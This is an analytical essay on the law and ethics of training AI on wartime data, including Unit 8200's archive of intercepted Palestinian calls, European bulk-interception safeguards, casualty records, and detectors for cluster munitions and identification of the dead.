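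The army would not answer specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said only that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology, to ensure that intelligence is as accurate as possible. It neither confirmed nor denied the training, and its reply does not address an objection from Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch. He told +972 Magazine and its partners that the speakers were not suspects, that their conversations were very private, and that the resulting tool might be used to cast suspicion on people.

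The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, describes an Arabic chatbot that the unit built on its own language model. Analysts used it to study reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot missed some modern slang, so officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it, and it sometimes returned pictures of pipes instead of weapons. It probably used the same model or an early version of it, but Ynet doesn't link the chatbot to the intercepted calls.

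According to Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026), 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures spoke anonymously in a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. They said the army identified people to kill by combining AI with monitoring of Gaza's entire telecoms network.

### Microsoft's decision to cut off services

The only known sanction on Unit 8200 came from a supplier, Microsoft, and concerned the storage of calls. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the unit kept a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

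On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises customers privacy. They reviewed the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

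Smith thanked *The Guardian* for information the company could not have obtained itself. A supplier that never looks at its customers' data has to rely on leaks to enforce a ban on mass surveillance, and most intelligence units don't leak. The sanction also came late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to a request for comment.

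The unit therefore lost some convenience in the cut-off but kept the recordings and any model trained on them. The cut-off still showed that a company can refuse a military customer over what the customer does with civilians' calls. Other suppliers could act earlier by requiring an intelligence customer to declare in the contract what kinds of communications it will store or train on, and to admit an independent auditor if there is credible evidence of a breach.

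### Soldiers on the radio

Russian units that invaded Ukraine in 2022 often talked over unencrypted radios, and both hobbyists and Ukrainian intelligence recorded them. In April of that year, *Wired* reported that Primer, a US company, had adapted its software to collect such transmissions, remove noise, transcribe and translate the speech, and pick out remarks relevant to the fighting. Its engineers retrained some of the models to recognise soldiers' slang for vehicles and weapons.

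Training on intercepted military radio traffic is much easier to justify than training on civilian conversations. The speakers are combatants using military equipment for military business, and they know the enemy may be listening. An order to move a tank column is of little use to an analyst the next day, so the army has no reason to keep a searchable archive of such orders for years. The model learns call signs, slang and the sound of a bad radio link, which help little in monitoring a family's conversations.

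Some intercepted military speech is private. Russian soldiers also used mobile phones to call home, and in September 2022 *The New York Times* published extracts from thousands of their calls that Ukrainian agencies had intercepted near Kyiv. The wives and mothers on the other end are civilians, and their half of the conversation doesn't become military just because the soldier is a lawful target. An army that trains on radio traffic should exclude these calls, along with channels that rescue workers and farmers use. Calls that may be evidence of crimes should be preserved for investigators, but that doesn't justify training on them.

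The justification for using intercepted radio traffic also depends on what the model is trained to do. Training a speaker-recognition model needs a separate justification from training a transcription model, even on the same recordings, because it teaches the model to identify who is speaking. A conscript's voice, unlike his call sign, can identify him long after the war.

### The European safeguards for bulk interception

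The European Court of Human Rights set out the most detailed rules for intercepting whole populations' communications in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The applicants challenged Britain's bulk collection of communications from cables that carry international traffic. The Court accepted that states may do this to protect national security, without requiring suspicion against each person. But it held that the process needs safeguards from beginning to end, and that Britain's process lacked some of them.

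The Court divides bulk interception into four stages. An agency intercepts and initially stores communications, applies search terms to them, has analysts examine the results, and then retains the data and uses or shares the product. The right to privacy applies at every stage, and the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each one. The interference with privacy generally grows from one stage to the next. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and the communication routes the agency is likely to tap. The authorisation must identify the types of search terms. The agency also needs prior internal approval for any term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address.

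Britain failed on several of these points. A government minister issued the warrants, the applications didn't identify categories of search terms, and search terms linked to individuals didn't need prior approval. The certificates that limited what analysts could read were also too general, using descriptions such as material that provided intelligence on terrorism.

The Court examines whether national law clearly defines eight matters. It has not applied this test to AI training, so the second column of the table extends its reasoning.

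| What national law must define | What this would require for training |
|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising bulk interception | The law names training as a permitted use and says for which kinds of model |
| Circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications | It says whether calls of no intelligence interest may enter a training set |
| Procedure for authorisation | An independent body approves the project before training starts |
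| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Developers record how they chose the calls and who listened to them for annotation |
| Precautions when sharing material | The rules cover contractors, allies and copies of the model |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on erasure | The agency sets a date for deleting the recordings and for reviewing or retiring the model |
| Independent supervision | Supervisors can inspect training logs and stop a project |
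| Independent review afterwards | Reviewers can order the agency to withdraw a model |

The sharing rules are particularly relevant to armies that pool their data. A state may pass intercepts to a foreign partner only if its own law sets out when it may do so, and it must ensure that the recipient can store the material securely and restrict further disclosure. Transfers must also be subject to independent control, with stronger protection for journalists' confidential material. These rules would protect much less than the Court intended if a state could avoid them by sending a model trained on the intercepts.

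### Whether training needs its own authorisation

The Court held that storing data about a person's private life is an interference, even if the data is in coded form that only a computer can read. It rejected Britain's argument that the only meaningful interference occurs when someone selects a communication for examination. Training would hardly count under that argument, since software processes the calls and an analyst may never hear them. Given the ruling, an agency can't defend training on the ground that no one listened to the calls.

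It is less clear that training is a further interference, distinct from interception and storage. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary on the judgment, reads it as no longer treating access to data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. An agency could argue by analogy that training is one more step in a process a warrant already covers, and that a court should consider it only as part of an overall assessment.

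Training should need its own authorisation even if this reading is right. The independent body has to know the purpose of the interception to judge whether it is necessary. If the warrant mentions only a search for people planning attacks, that body has not considered whether the agency needs a language model or could train one on other data. The judgment also treats initial interception as a fairly minor interference when the agency immediately discards part of what it collects. But training gives the agency its only reason to keep the call about the school.

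The authorisation should name the model's task, the calls developers may use, the people who will have access to the model, and the date the permission ends. Connecting the finished model to an archive of calls should need another approval, because the risk to an individual rises sharply once an officer can ask about them by name.

A 2024 amendment to Britain's Investigatory Powers Act created lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, a category that clearly excludes private phone calls. Parliament made the change partly because the intelligence agencies had found the older rules an obstacle to training machine-learning models.

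### Translation, warnings and wrongful suspicion

The best security argument for training on intercepts is that it could improve translation. In October 2017, *Haaretz* reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" post into Hebrew as "attack them". A model that understood his dialect might have prevented the arrest. Armies also have too few linguists, and a warning translated a week after it is intercepted may come too late.

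A translation model doesn't need a whole population's calls. Researchers have long recorded phone conversations in Levantine Arabic between volunteers who knew they were being recorded, and an army could pay for thousands more hours. It could not buy 11 million hours, roughly the size of Unit 8200's dataset, but it would need that much only for a general model that can handle anything Palestinians talk about. A source told +972 Magazine that spoken Arabic barely exists online in the quantity needed. This shows that the unit's chosen model required unusual data, but not that Israel's security required the model.

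The evidence that mass surveillance provides warning is mixed. Supporters say that small countries with powerful enemies need every technical advantage. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told reporters, according to the NZ Herald, that identifying enemy capabilities faster makes wars shorter and less deadly. Israel's security service reportedly stopped some knife attacks in 2015 after algorithms flagged young Palestinians' social media activity. Yet on 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza, one of the most closely watched places in the world. Early reports suggested that women soldiers who monitored the border had raised concerns that their superiors didn't take seriously, and a better model wouldn't have helped if officers ignored its warnings.

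More precise intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to more careful attacks. According to Ynet, Israel's Unit 8200 used an AI audio tool to estimate where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was calling from. An airstrike killed him on 31 October 2023, and human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths. Israel also used the tool to search for hostages, which is a much better justification for using it.

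When few people are planning attacks, a model that searches intercepted messages for them is likely to flag mostly people who are not. Suppose a model scans the messages of a million adults, 500 of whom are planning an attack. If it flags 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of everyone else, it will correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 9,995, so only about 4 percent of the people on its list will be planning an attack. Officers could use a list like this to decide whom to look at more carefully, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests.

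In the West Bank, the army may hold people in administrative detention for renewable six-month periods without charge, on evidence they can't see. A man detained because the software misread a joke can't point out the mistake. One source said that a commander sometimes just wants 100 arrests a month in his area. In that case, a long list of weak suspicions is more useful to him than a short, accurate one. If developers later use those arrests as examples of "suspects", the model will learn whom the army tends to arrest instead of who is dangerous.

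### Lahmann's argument about collective political costs

The harms described so far fall on individuals, and privacy law is designed to limit them. Lahmann (2025) argues in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare* that this focus on individuals misses the most serious harm, which is to a people's ability to act together politically.

Lahmann's argument starts from the law of targeting. Armies must verify their targets, and a machine-learning system used for this needs large amounts of recent data from the place where it will operate. An army can therefore present constant surveillance of a population as a way of protecting civilians. He thinks attempts such as Lubin's to derive privacy protection from the duty of constant care will fail because the duty exists mainly to prevent death and injury. If more data might prevent a mistaken attack, an army can always say that its collection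 is not excessive.

Lahmann also criticises anomaly detection, in which a system learns what is normal in a population and flags departures from it. The length of a phone call or a night away from home can trigger a flag. Drawing on the political theorists Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt, he argues that political movements often begin in spontaneous action. He says a system that treats unusual behaviour as a threat suppresses such action before it can grow. He concludes that these systems violate a people's right to self-determination, because the right covers the process of forming a political will as well as the result.

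If people think the army understands everything they say on the phone, they may stop organising a strike or a protest even if the model never names any of them. Anonymising the calls would not reduce this harm. Sources' accounts of tracking activists and searching for "troublemaking" suggest that the concern is realistic. The European Court of Human Rights shares part of this concern. It requires safeguards because secret surveillance can undermine or even destroy democratic processes. So Lahmann is too quick to call the privacy approach futile. Requiring agencies to discard irrelevant calls would protect the group as well as the individual.

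The argument is weaker as an objection to training in general, because it concerns surveillance and systems that detect deviations, and a model that only translates does neither. Lahmann bases his claim that such systems inevitably prevent spontaneous action on political theory. Interviews or surveys could show how far Palestinians have changed what they say and do, but the effect of AI would be hard to separate because, as he acknowledges, the occupation also restricts political life in many other ways. His argument is strongest when one army controls the phone network, the checkpoints and the prisons, and trains a model on data from everyone who lives under its rule.

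### The tests in order

International humanitarian law permits an army to intercept enemy radio traffic, and training a transcription model on the recordings raises few legal problems. Training on an occupied population's calls is much harder to justify legally. An occupier may take security measures that the war makes necessary, but an archive of everyone's conversations goes well beyond what is necessary. Israel is not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies in the occupied territories, although the International Court of Justice found in 2004 that it does. A company that stores or processes the calls in the European Union very probably has duties under the GDPR, wherever the speakers live.

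Training a model on intercepted military radio serves a purpose close to that of collecting it, because an army intercepts transmissions to understand the enemy's orders and the model does this faster. If an army records a population's calls to find attackers, training on calls unrelated to any attack serves a new purpose. An army can hide the change by calling both purposes "security", so the authorising body should insist on the narrower description.

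Neither soldiers nor civilians consent to interception. The need to defend against an enemy force can justify training on its soldiers' radio traffic, at least during the same war. Civilians under occupation have done nothing to lose their claim to privacy, and they can't avoid the network the army monitors. If the army asked for their consent, their agreement would mean little because the army can arrest them. Paid volunteers outside the army's control could consent, which is another reason to commission recordings.

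The Unit 8200 dataset, as the sources describe it, should not be used for training because it came from secret surveillance of a whole population. More than a decade ago, former members of the unit testified that they had monitored uninvolved civilians to find information for blackmailing them, such as their debts, illnesses or sexual orientation. A developer who receives part of the archive cannot know which calls came from such operations. The origin of military radio recordings is acceptable if a log records the channel, the date and the unit that intercepted them.

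Calls are somewhat easier to protect technically than drone footage because each call carries a phone number. A developer using differential privacy can treat all the calls from one number as a single record without having to track faces. But families share phones, and because a call has at least two speakers, the guarantee would have to cover both ends of the line. Removing names protects the speakers much less than differential privacy does, as with the interviewers' notes in the aid agency's register. None of these measures stops an officer from using the finished model to search the original recordings.

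Later use is the hardest test for a general dialect model to pass. The model could serve doctors and aid workers, but it could equally help police forces and other armies monitor anyone who speaks the dialect. The usual advice to keep such a model on its owner's servers doesn't help when people have reason to fear the owner. A model of Russian military slang has far fewer uses outside the war.

A ministry can therefore approve a transcription model trained on logged military radio, provided that the developer excludes calls home and doesn't train it to recognise speakers. It should reject any model trained on the Unit 8200 archive. If a supplier offers an Arabic speech model without saying where the recordings came from, the ministry should ask for the batch records and the speakers' agreements before testing the model.

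## Casualty records and evidence of atrocities

A casualty record is a file of who died, where, when and how. If a strike hits the truck on the village road and kills the woman with the bicycle, someone may record her death in one. The people who keep these records mostly want to help victims, as do many of the developers who ask to train models on them. That makes the purpose test easier to pass, but a leak could still harm her family, and someone could still wrongly tell a mother that her son is dead.

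### How a death enters the record

States have long counted their own military dead, but Giger notes in *Casualty recording in armed conflict* that close attention to civilian deaths was rare or inconsistent until recently. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has recorded casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine, Yemen and elsewhere, and describes its method in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019).

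For the woman on the road, a recorder using this method would note the place and date, the type of incident, the number of people killed or injured, the cause of death, her civilian status and the alleged perpetrator. The recorder would also try to establish her age, sex and name. In a war, recorders include deaths even when they don't have a name. The unidentified dead may be mostly women and children, so leaving them out would distort the record.

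Each piece of information generally needs confirmation from two more independent sources. If a neighbour saw the strike, one more source, such as the clinic's log, may be enough. Several news sites that repeat one agency's report count as a single source. The UN's usual standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", well below what a criminal court needs to convict. Files used as training labels may therefore name a perpetrator who is only alleged, and a recorded casualty doesn't imply a violation of the law. A model trained on these labels to predict who carried out an attack would partly learn to predict whom people blamed.

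The other main text is Every Casualty Worldwide's *Standards for Casualty Recording* (2016). The charity, now called Every Casualty Counts, drew up the 58 standards with about thirty organisations. Its *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* lists five principles behind them: do no harm, transparency, inclusiveness, consistency and responsibility. Consistency matters a great deal for training. Every Casualty's *What data should casualty recorders collect?* allows recorders to use broad categories such as "child" or "teenager" when they don't know an exact age. A developer who merges two lists needs both groups' codebooks, because one group may record an eighteen-year-old as a teenager and the other as an adult.

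Casualty recorders follow the standards unevenly. Brealey (2020), in *Practitioner conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording*, assessed four organisations through interviews and, in three cases, visits. They included Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action, and a forensic foundation in Guatemala. Of the standards, 26 percent were met by all four organisations and 5 percent by none. The organisations did worst on security. All four already knew the standards, and some had helped develop them, so other groups may well do worse. Before a group hands over its files for training, an ethics board should ask how it stores them, even if the group cites the standards on its website.

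### What families and witnesses can ask for

The consent rules mainly cover the people who supply information. Standard 33 requires recorders to obtain witnesses' informed consent. OHCHR wants each source to consent to the specific use after learning how it could affect their safety. Recorders keep contact details so that they can ask again if the use changes. A neighbour who agreed to help with a UN report has therefore not agreed to let anyone train a model on her information, and a developer can't easily claim that she was unreachable.

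Even when people have consented, recorders must assess the risk to sources and victims each time they consider sharing information, and they may decide not to share it. Sharing records for AI training therefore requires a new assessment.

Relatives' control over a casualty record can depend on whether they supplied the information. If a dead woman's sister gave her name to the casualty recorder, the sister is a source and can limit how the name is used. If the name came from a clinic, the consent rules don't clearly give the family a veto. A developer whose model will use the woman's name, face or medical details should still ask the family for permission, through the recorder.

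OHCHR requires casualty recorders to have formal security procedures from collection to storage, control access to their records, and keep the system safe if they suddenly have to flee. It warns that sorting deaths by ethnicity or religion can inflame tensions or expose a community to more harm. OHCHR's own database stores the level of consent for each case and a log of who has received the information. A developer can use the consent field to leave out people who didn't agree, and the log to identify which partners must delete their copies.

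### What the living owe the dead

The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, but its preamble lets member states protect dead people's data, and a few do. Denmark protects a person's data for ten years after death, and Italy lets relatives exercise some of the person's rights for family reasons. Elsewhere, a developer may have data protection duties only towards the living people in a casualty record, such as a neighbour or sister. A DNA profile from a body also reveals something about living relatives.

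Articles 15 to 17 of the First Geneva Convention require armies to search for the dead, protect bodies from looting, record whatever helps to identify dead enemy soldiers, and bury them honourably in marked graves. The army must then send the details to the other side through an official bureau and a central agency run by the ICRC. The Fourth Convention is weaker on dead civilians, since it requires parties to help search for them only as far as military considerations allow. Additional Protocol I bases these duties mainly on families' right to know what happened to their relatives. The ICRC's study of customary law finds that parties must record available information about the dead before disposing of the bodies, including in civil wars.

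Every Casualty Counts, which contributed to the ICRC's revised commentaries on the Conventions, writes that the commentaries make clear that every party is obliged to ensure that casualties are recorded. Lawyers give weight to the commentaries, but states are not bound by them.

These duties are a good reason to train a model that identifies bodies, but not to train a targeting model on the same photographs, even if the same army holds them. The duty to respect the dead also affects how a developer treats images of them. Under the International Criminal Court's definition, the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity can be committed against the dead, and in 2016 a German court convicted a man who had posed with severed heads in Syria. Such pictures may be both evidence of a crime and part of one. Training on them in private is hardly such an outrage, but an image generator that could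 reproduce them on request would come much closer.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* that some interests, such as an interest in one's reputation, survive death and that other people can still harm them. The older view, which goes back to Epicurus, is that a person who no longer exists can't suffer harm, so respect for the dead is concern for the living. A decision-maker can usually avoid the question, because the family's grief and the public's trust in recorders support the same restrictions. It matters most when no relative survives, because on the Epicurean view nobody is left to object. That seems a good reason to be suspicious of the Epicurean view.

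The dead person's own wishes should come first if anyone knows them. A resident who posted a last video and asked people to share it expressed a wish about its use, though probably not about training AI. After that, close relatives are usually the best people to ask. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that relatives' grief deserves protection. In 2007 it upheld a French order requiring a magazine that had printed a photograph of a murdered official's body to state that his family had not agreed.

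Relatives should be able to veto the use of identifiable images, voices and medical details in a training set, but not the recording of a death or the use of a file in a prosecution. With a broader veto, a family could block an investigation that other families need, or a government could pressure a widow into denying how her husband died. If relatives disagree, the developer can leave the record out and lose little. If the whole family died, an association of survivors from the same place could decide. An army that holds an enemy soldier's body has duties towards him but no right to consent for him.

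### Searching an archive for cluster munitions

Some training helps victims without using their images. Mnemonic, a Berlin charity, preserves video that may document war crimes. According to The Economist's 2021 article *AI helps scour video archives for evidence of human-rights abuses*, playing its Syrian collection without a break would have taken until 2061, or about 350,000 hours. Mnemonic wanted to find clips of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and to prove that their use on civilians was systematic.

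Harvey, a programmer in Berlin, began work on the problem with the charity's Syrian Archive in 2017. His project, VFRAME, trains object detectors, which need at least 2,000 different pictures of each type of bomblet, and preferably 10,000. To get enough, Harvey 3D-printed replicas, added rust and scuffs to some, and photographed them among rubble, leaves and mud with old and new phones. In tests on parts of the Syrian and Yemeni archives, the software found roughly 65 percent of the clips that showed any of a few munition types.

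The best-documented VFRAME model came later and detects the 9N235/9N210, a submunition common in Ukraine. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes how the team took about 200 photographs of a real submunition, with the explosive removed, at a military bomb disposal centre. From these they built a digital model accurate to less than a millimetre, then rendered more than 10,000 scenes with different light, dirt, damage and lenses. The software labelled the images itself, so nobody had to draw boxes. In tests on the team's photographs of real submunitions and printed replicas, the detector found 2,076 of 2,099 examples and raised 63 false alarms.

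Meedan's *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations* reports that the partners have since processed about 3.5 million videos and, in one project, detected evidence of cluster munitions in around 1,000. Meedan supports the work and has no reason to understate its results, but the figures are plausible.

A detector like this can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 clips in an archive of 3.5 million show a submunition. A detector that catches 65 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag about 35,600 clips, of which 650 are right. That error rate would be disastrous in a list of people to attack, but investigators would have to watch only about 1 percent of the archive, and dismissing a false alarm takes a minute or two. The 350 missed clips are the more serious problem, since one of them might be the only record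 of a particular attack. Investigators therefore shouldn't treat an empty search as evidence that no attack happened.

A detection also doesn't show who fired the weapon. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian rockets carrying these same submunitions had killed civilians in Izium. An investigator who assumed every detection came from a Russian attack would get such cases wrong.

### Putting names to the dead

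Identifying a body is harder than identifying a bomblet, and a mistake hurts people directly. In March 2022 Ukraine began using Clearview AI, whose face database regulators in several European countries had found unlawful. An official uploads a photograph of a dead soldier's face, and the software turns the face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest matches among images collected from the internet. In April 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers in the first 50 days of the war. Volunteers known as the IT Army said they had used such identifications to inform the families of 582 dead soldiers, and had sent some families photographs of the bodies.

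Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called notifying the families of dead Russian soldiers a courtesy to their mothers. Russia kept its losses secret, so some families might otherwise have waited years for news. This is a serious argument because families have a right to know. It justifies telling them that a soldier is dead and where his body is, but not sending a photograph of his corpse to a mother who didn't ask for it. Fedorov also said that contacting families would help dispel the myth of a bloodless "special operation", so the messages served as propaganda too. The ICRC has an agency for passing on such news. If Russia blocked it, Ukraine could have offered relatives a searchable list without pictures.

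Nobody has published how many of the 582 identifications were correct. If Clearview's software wrongly matched a dead man's face to a stranger's picture once in ten million comparisons, one search of its 2 billion VKontakte images would still return about 200 wrong pictures. If the man never had an account, every result would be wrong. Injury makes matching harder, and researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found in 2019 that recognition also grew worse as bodies decomposed. A face match is a lead that an official should check against identity tags, documents, fingerprints or DNA before anyone contacts a family.

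A developer could also train a model to recognize injured faces more accurately, using photographs of bodies paired with the names of the dead. This could help forensic teams, but only if the names had been independently verified. If a name were based only on a facial recognition program's best guess, the new model would learn that program's mistakes.

Matching written records is safer because nobody needs to look at a body. In 2014 Price, Gohdes and Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group compared five lists of people killed in Syria for the UN human rights office. The lists held 318,910 records with a full name, date and place, and many deaths appeared in more than one record. An Arabic speaker judged whether sample pairs of records described the same person, and a model learned from those judgments. Merging the duplicates left 191,369 separate killings.

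Such a collection contains about 51 billion possible pairs, so software first has to discard the obviously different ones. The model may then wrongly join two people's records, which leaves one death uncounted, or miss a match, which counts one death twice. These errors may partly cancel out in a national total, but not for a family. A tool that tells relatives which grave to visit should therefore only suggest candidates for a forensic team to confirm. OHCHR eventually stopped trying to produce Syrian casualty figures because reliable information was so hard to get, a problem no matching model could have fixed.

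Developers also use AI to reconstruct the faces of missing people. Forgione and Mahadinah (2026), in *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, warn that these images can shock families and may be only speculation. They add that the training data usually contains too many white faces, which makes errors more likely in the images most of these families would see.

### Learning from war wounds

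Wounded patients can usually speak for themselves once they recover, so medical models trained on their data are easier to justify than models trained on data from the dead. In *Lessons of War* (2015), Forsberg and colleagues used data from 73 American service members with 116 severe combat wounds. Surgeons need to know when they can close such a wound without it reopening. The team collected blood, wound fluid and tissue at each operation, then trained a model on measurements from these samples and the clinical notes to predict which wounds would fail to heal. The best version used ten variables and had an AUC of 0.79, which made it useful but far from reliable enough to replace a surgeon.

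The team also studied 18 injured civilians and found similar inflammatory responses, which suggests the model might work outside the army. This finding doesn't show that the model would work for a child or an elderly woman in a village clinic without a laboratory. A developer who wants to help such patients needs data from them, but the hospitals that hold it often have the least time to ask for consent.

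Records of which injuries killed people could help weapons designers as well as doctors. Hospitals should therefore release wound data only for work on treatment, through a closed training platform, and keep the right to refuse other projects. Medical confidentiality gives them a stronger basis for these limits than most data owners have.

### When synthetic images can replace real ones

Synthetic data can replace pictures of victims if the model has to recognise an object that somebody can measure. One example is the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas canister made by Safariland. *Objects of violence* (2020) notes that public pictures of it are relatively rare. *Detecting Tear Gas Canisters With Limited Training Data* (2022) compares several ways to deal with this shortage and finds that adding synthetic images to the training set can improve results, as can adapting a good existing detector.

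Rendered images are usually too clean and too alike. Harvey and LeBrun warn that a model trained on them will get misleadingly high scores if developers test it only on other rendered images, because the test images share the textures of the training images. This is why they photographed replicas outdoors. However, only 44 of the 2,099 examples in their own test came from social media, the source of most material in an archive like Mnemonic's. The detector missed 23 examples in all. If all 23 were among those 44, it would have found fewer than half of the submunitions in the most realistic pictures. The published total doesn't rule this out, although the examples shown from social media look good.

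Real scenes also contain things that nobody thought to simulate. Blasts can strip a submunition down to a plain metal tube, which VFRAME deliberately ignores to avoid false alarms. Syrian video is blurrier than Ukrainian video, so a model trained on sharp images may fail on older archives unless the developer degrades the training images to match. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which collects evidence of war crimes, gave up on another video search tool, E-LAMP, after two years. It needed too much computing power and maintenance, and searches for small missiles ready to launch typically returned electricity poles. A buyer should ask for a score on clips from the archive in question, labelled by people who had no part in building the model.

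Simulation works much less well for people than for munitions, because a designer can measure a bomblet but not how a crowd runs from a second strike or how a frightened child hides. An AI image generator could produce such scenes, but one trained on images of real victims might reproduce some of those images, as generators of medical scans have reproduced patients' scans. Synthetic data can teach a model about faces in general, but identifying a particular dead man requires real data about him to match against.

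Realistic replicas also create risks, and Harvey and LeBrun note that releasing synthetic pictures could feed misinformation and reduce trust in genuine documentation. Developers should mark each synthetic file and store it separately from the archive. Otherwise, a defence lawyer may ask which of the bomblets in the prosecution's pictures are printed replicas.

### Reuse, distress and damage to evidence

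Records that help protect people can also show an attacker where to find them. Amnesty International recruited 6,438 volunteers to map 326,000 square kilometres of Darfur, and some of its researchers worked on extending the effort with machine learning. A risk assessment stopped them from publishing a paper on it. An Amnesty staff member told RESET, in *AI and Digital Volunteers Team Up to Help Amnesty*, that they didn't want to give the Sudanese government a "hit list" of the places it had missed. The model itself could have caused the same harm, because a program that finds destroyed villages has to distinguish them from intact ones.

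Evidence of atrocities can also become intelligence for peacekeepers. The Economist quotes a UN official who hopes that VFRAME will help them track armed groups. That could save lives, but a villager who filmed an attack for a court might not have done so if the armed group could guess that peacekeepers would use the video to track it. Forgione and Mahadinah describe a similar danger for survivors of sexual violence, whose accounts might reach third parties without their knowledge and expose them to retaliation. Social media companies use the same kind of software to delete violent video, so a classifier trained to find evidence could also help destroy it.

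Watching the material can also harm the people who review it. A UN team that investigated Islamic State crimes in Iraq had more than a year's worth of video to review, and its head told The Economist that secondary trauma kept staff turnover high. Annotators' work is harder in one respect, since they may have to trace the outline of a body frame by frame. An annotator from the country where the footage was filmed may also recognise someone in it. Employers can turn off the sound, show small grey previews first, limit hours and let anyone refuse a file without losing pay. The most effective measure is to label fewer real bodies. A munitions detector can be trained on rendered pictures without labelling any, and one that works well spares reviewers many hours of other footage.

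Preparing files for training can also weaken them as evidence. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, published a common method for handling online evidence, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). Lawyers typically have to establish a file's authenticity and chain of custody before a court will admit it. If investigators collected or preserved a file by unsound methods, nobody can rely on it to establish facts. A developer who crops, sharpens or renames the only copy of a video could make it useless as evidence against the person who ordered the attack it shows.

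Developers can easily train AI on evidence of atrocities without altering the originals. The archive keeps each original file and stores its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer trains only on copies. When a model flags a clip, investigators record the model's version and confidence threshold, and a munitions expert examines the original. The expert can explain the identification to a judge, whereas even a neural network's developer may be unable to explain why it chose a particular frame. Nesta, a British research foundation that described a similar detector for British-made cluster munitions, found that experts still had to verify the flagged videos. Courts may also reject evidence that someone obtained by violating privacy or other rights, so an unlawful face search could hurt a prosecutor's case more than it helps.

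### Applying the tests to victims' data

The law supports identifying and recording the dead but leaves gaps in the protection of their data. A charity in the EU must follow the GDPR when it handles data about witnesses, relatives and wounded survivors, and cannot use a defence exemption. A developer should handle data about the dead in the same files as if the GDPR covered it, because separating the living from the dead is often impossible during a war.

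A system that detects illegal attacks, a program that removes duplicate death records and a tool that matches bodies to missing people all serve purposes close to those of the original records. Improving surgery is also close to the purpose of a medical file. OHCHR recommends regular publication of casualty findings, so a company can download many of them. But publishing them in memory of the dead doesn't make a commercial model compatible with that purpose.

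The dead can't consent, and the possible substitutes for consent are weaker than for the living because the dead can't benefit. Relatives should decide about identifiable material. A public interest in establishing the truth is enough for names, dates and places, provided the recorder has checked the risk to sources.

The origin of the material matters even when the aim is good. Prosecutors can use trophy photographs and videos from captured fighters' phones as evidence, and to train a model under their control that searches for more, but this material shouldn't be used to train a general image model. Clearview built its face recognition database by scraping photographs from the web without consent, so an agency identifying the dead should try identity tags, DNA and relatives' own photographs before using it.

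Models that identify the dead can't work on anonymous records, which limits how far technical measures can protect the people in them. The agency that holds the records should run the model itself, show relatives only confirmed results, and limit how many copies of the records exist, since a 2022 data breach forced the Red Cross to take its family-tracing systems offline. Privacy is much easier to protect when training munitions detectors, because the developer can keep people out of the images altogether.

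Whether a model should be approved depends on how it could be used later. A detector for one type of submunition is of little use for hunting people, although the method behind it is easier to misuse. Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen (2026) train a recogniser of military vehicles on images rendered in Blender, the same 3D software used for the submunition detector. A map of surviving villages or a face recogniser trained on enemy dead could do great harm if it passed to a new owner.

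An archive can approve a munitions detector if the developer has tested it on the archive's own clips and an expert checks every result that reaches a court. An aid agency can approve a matching tool if forensic staff confirm each identification and the tool stays within the agency. A hospital can approve a wound model for treatment if patients consent, or if an ethics board approves when they can't. All three should refuse to let an army train face recognition, or a company train an image generator, on images of the dead, even if the applicant promises to help the families.
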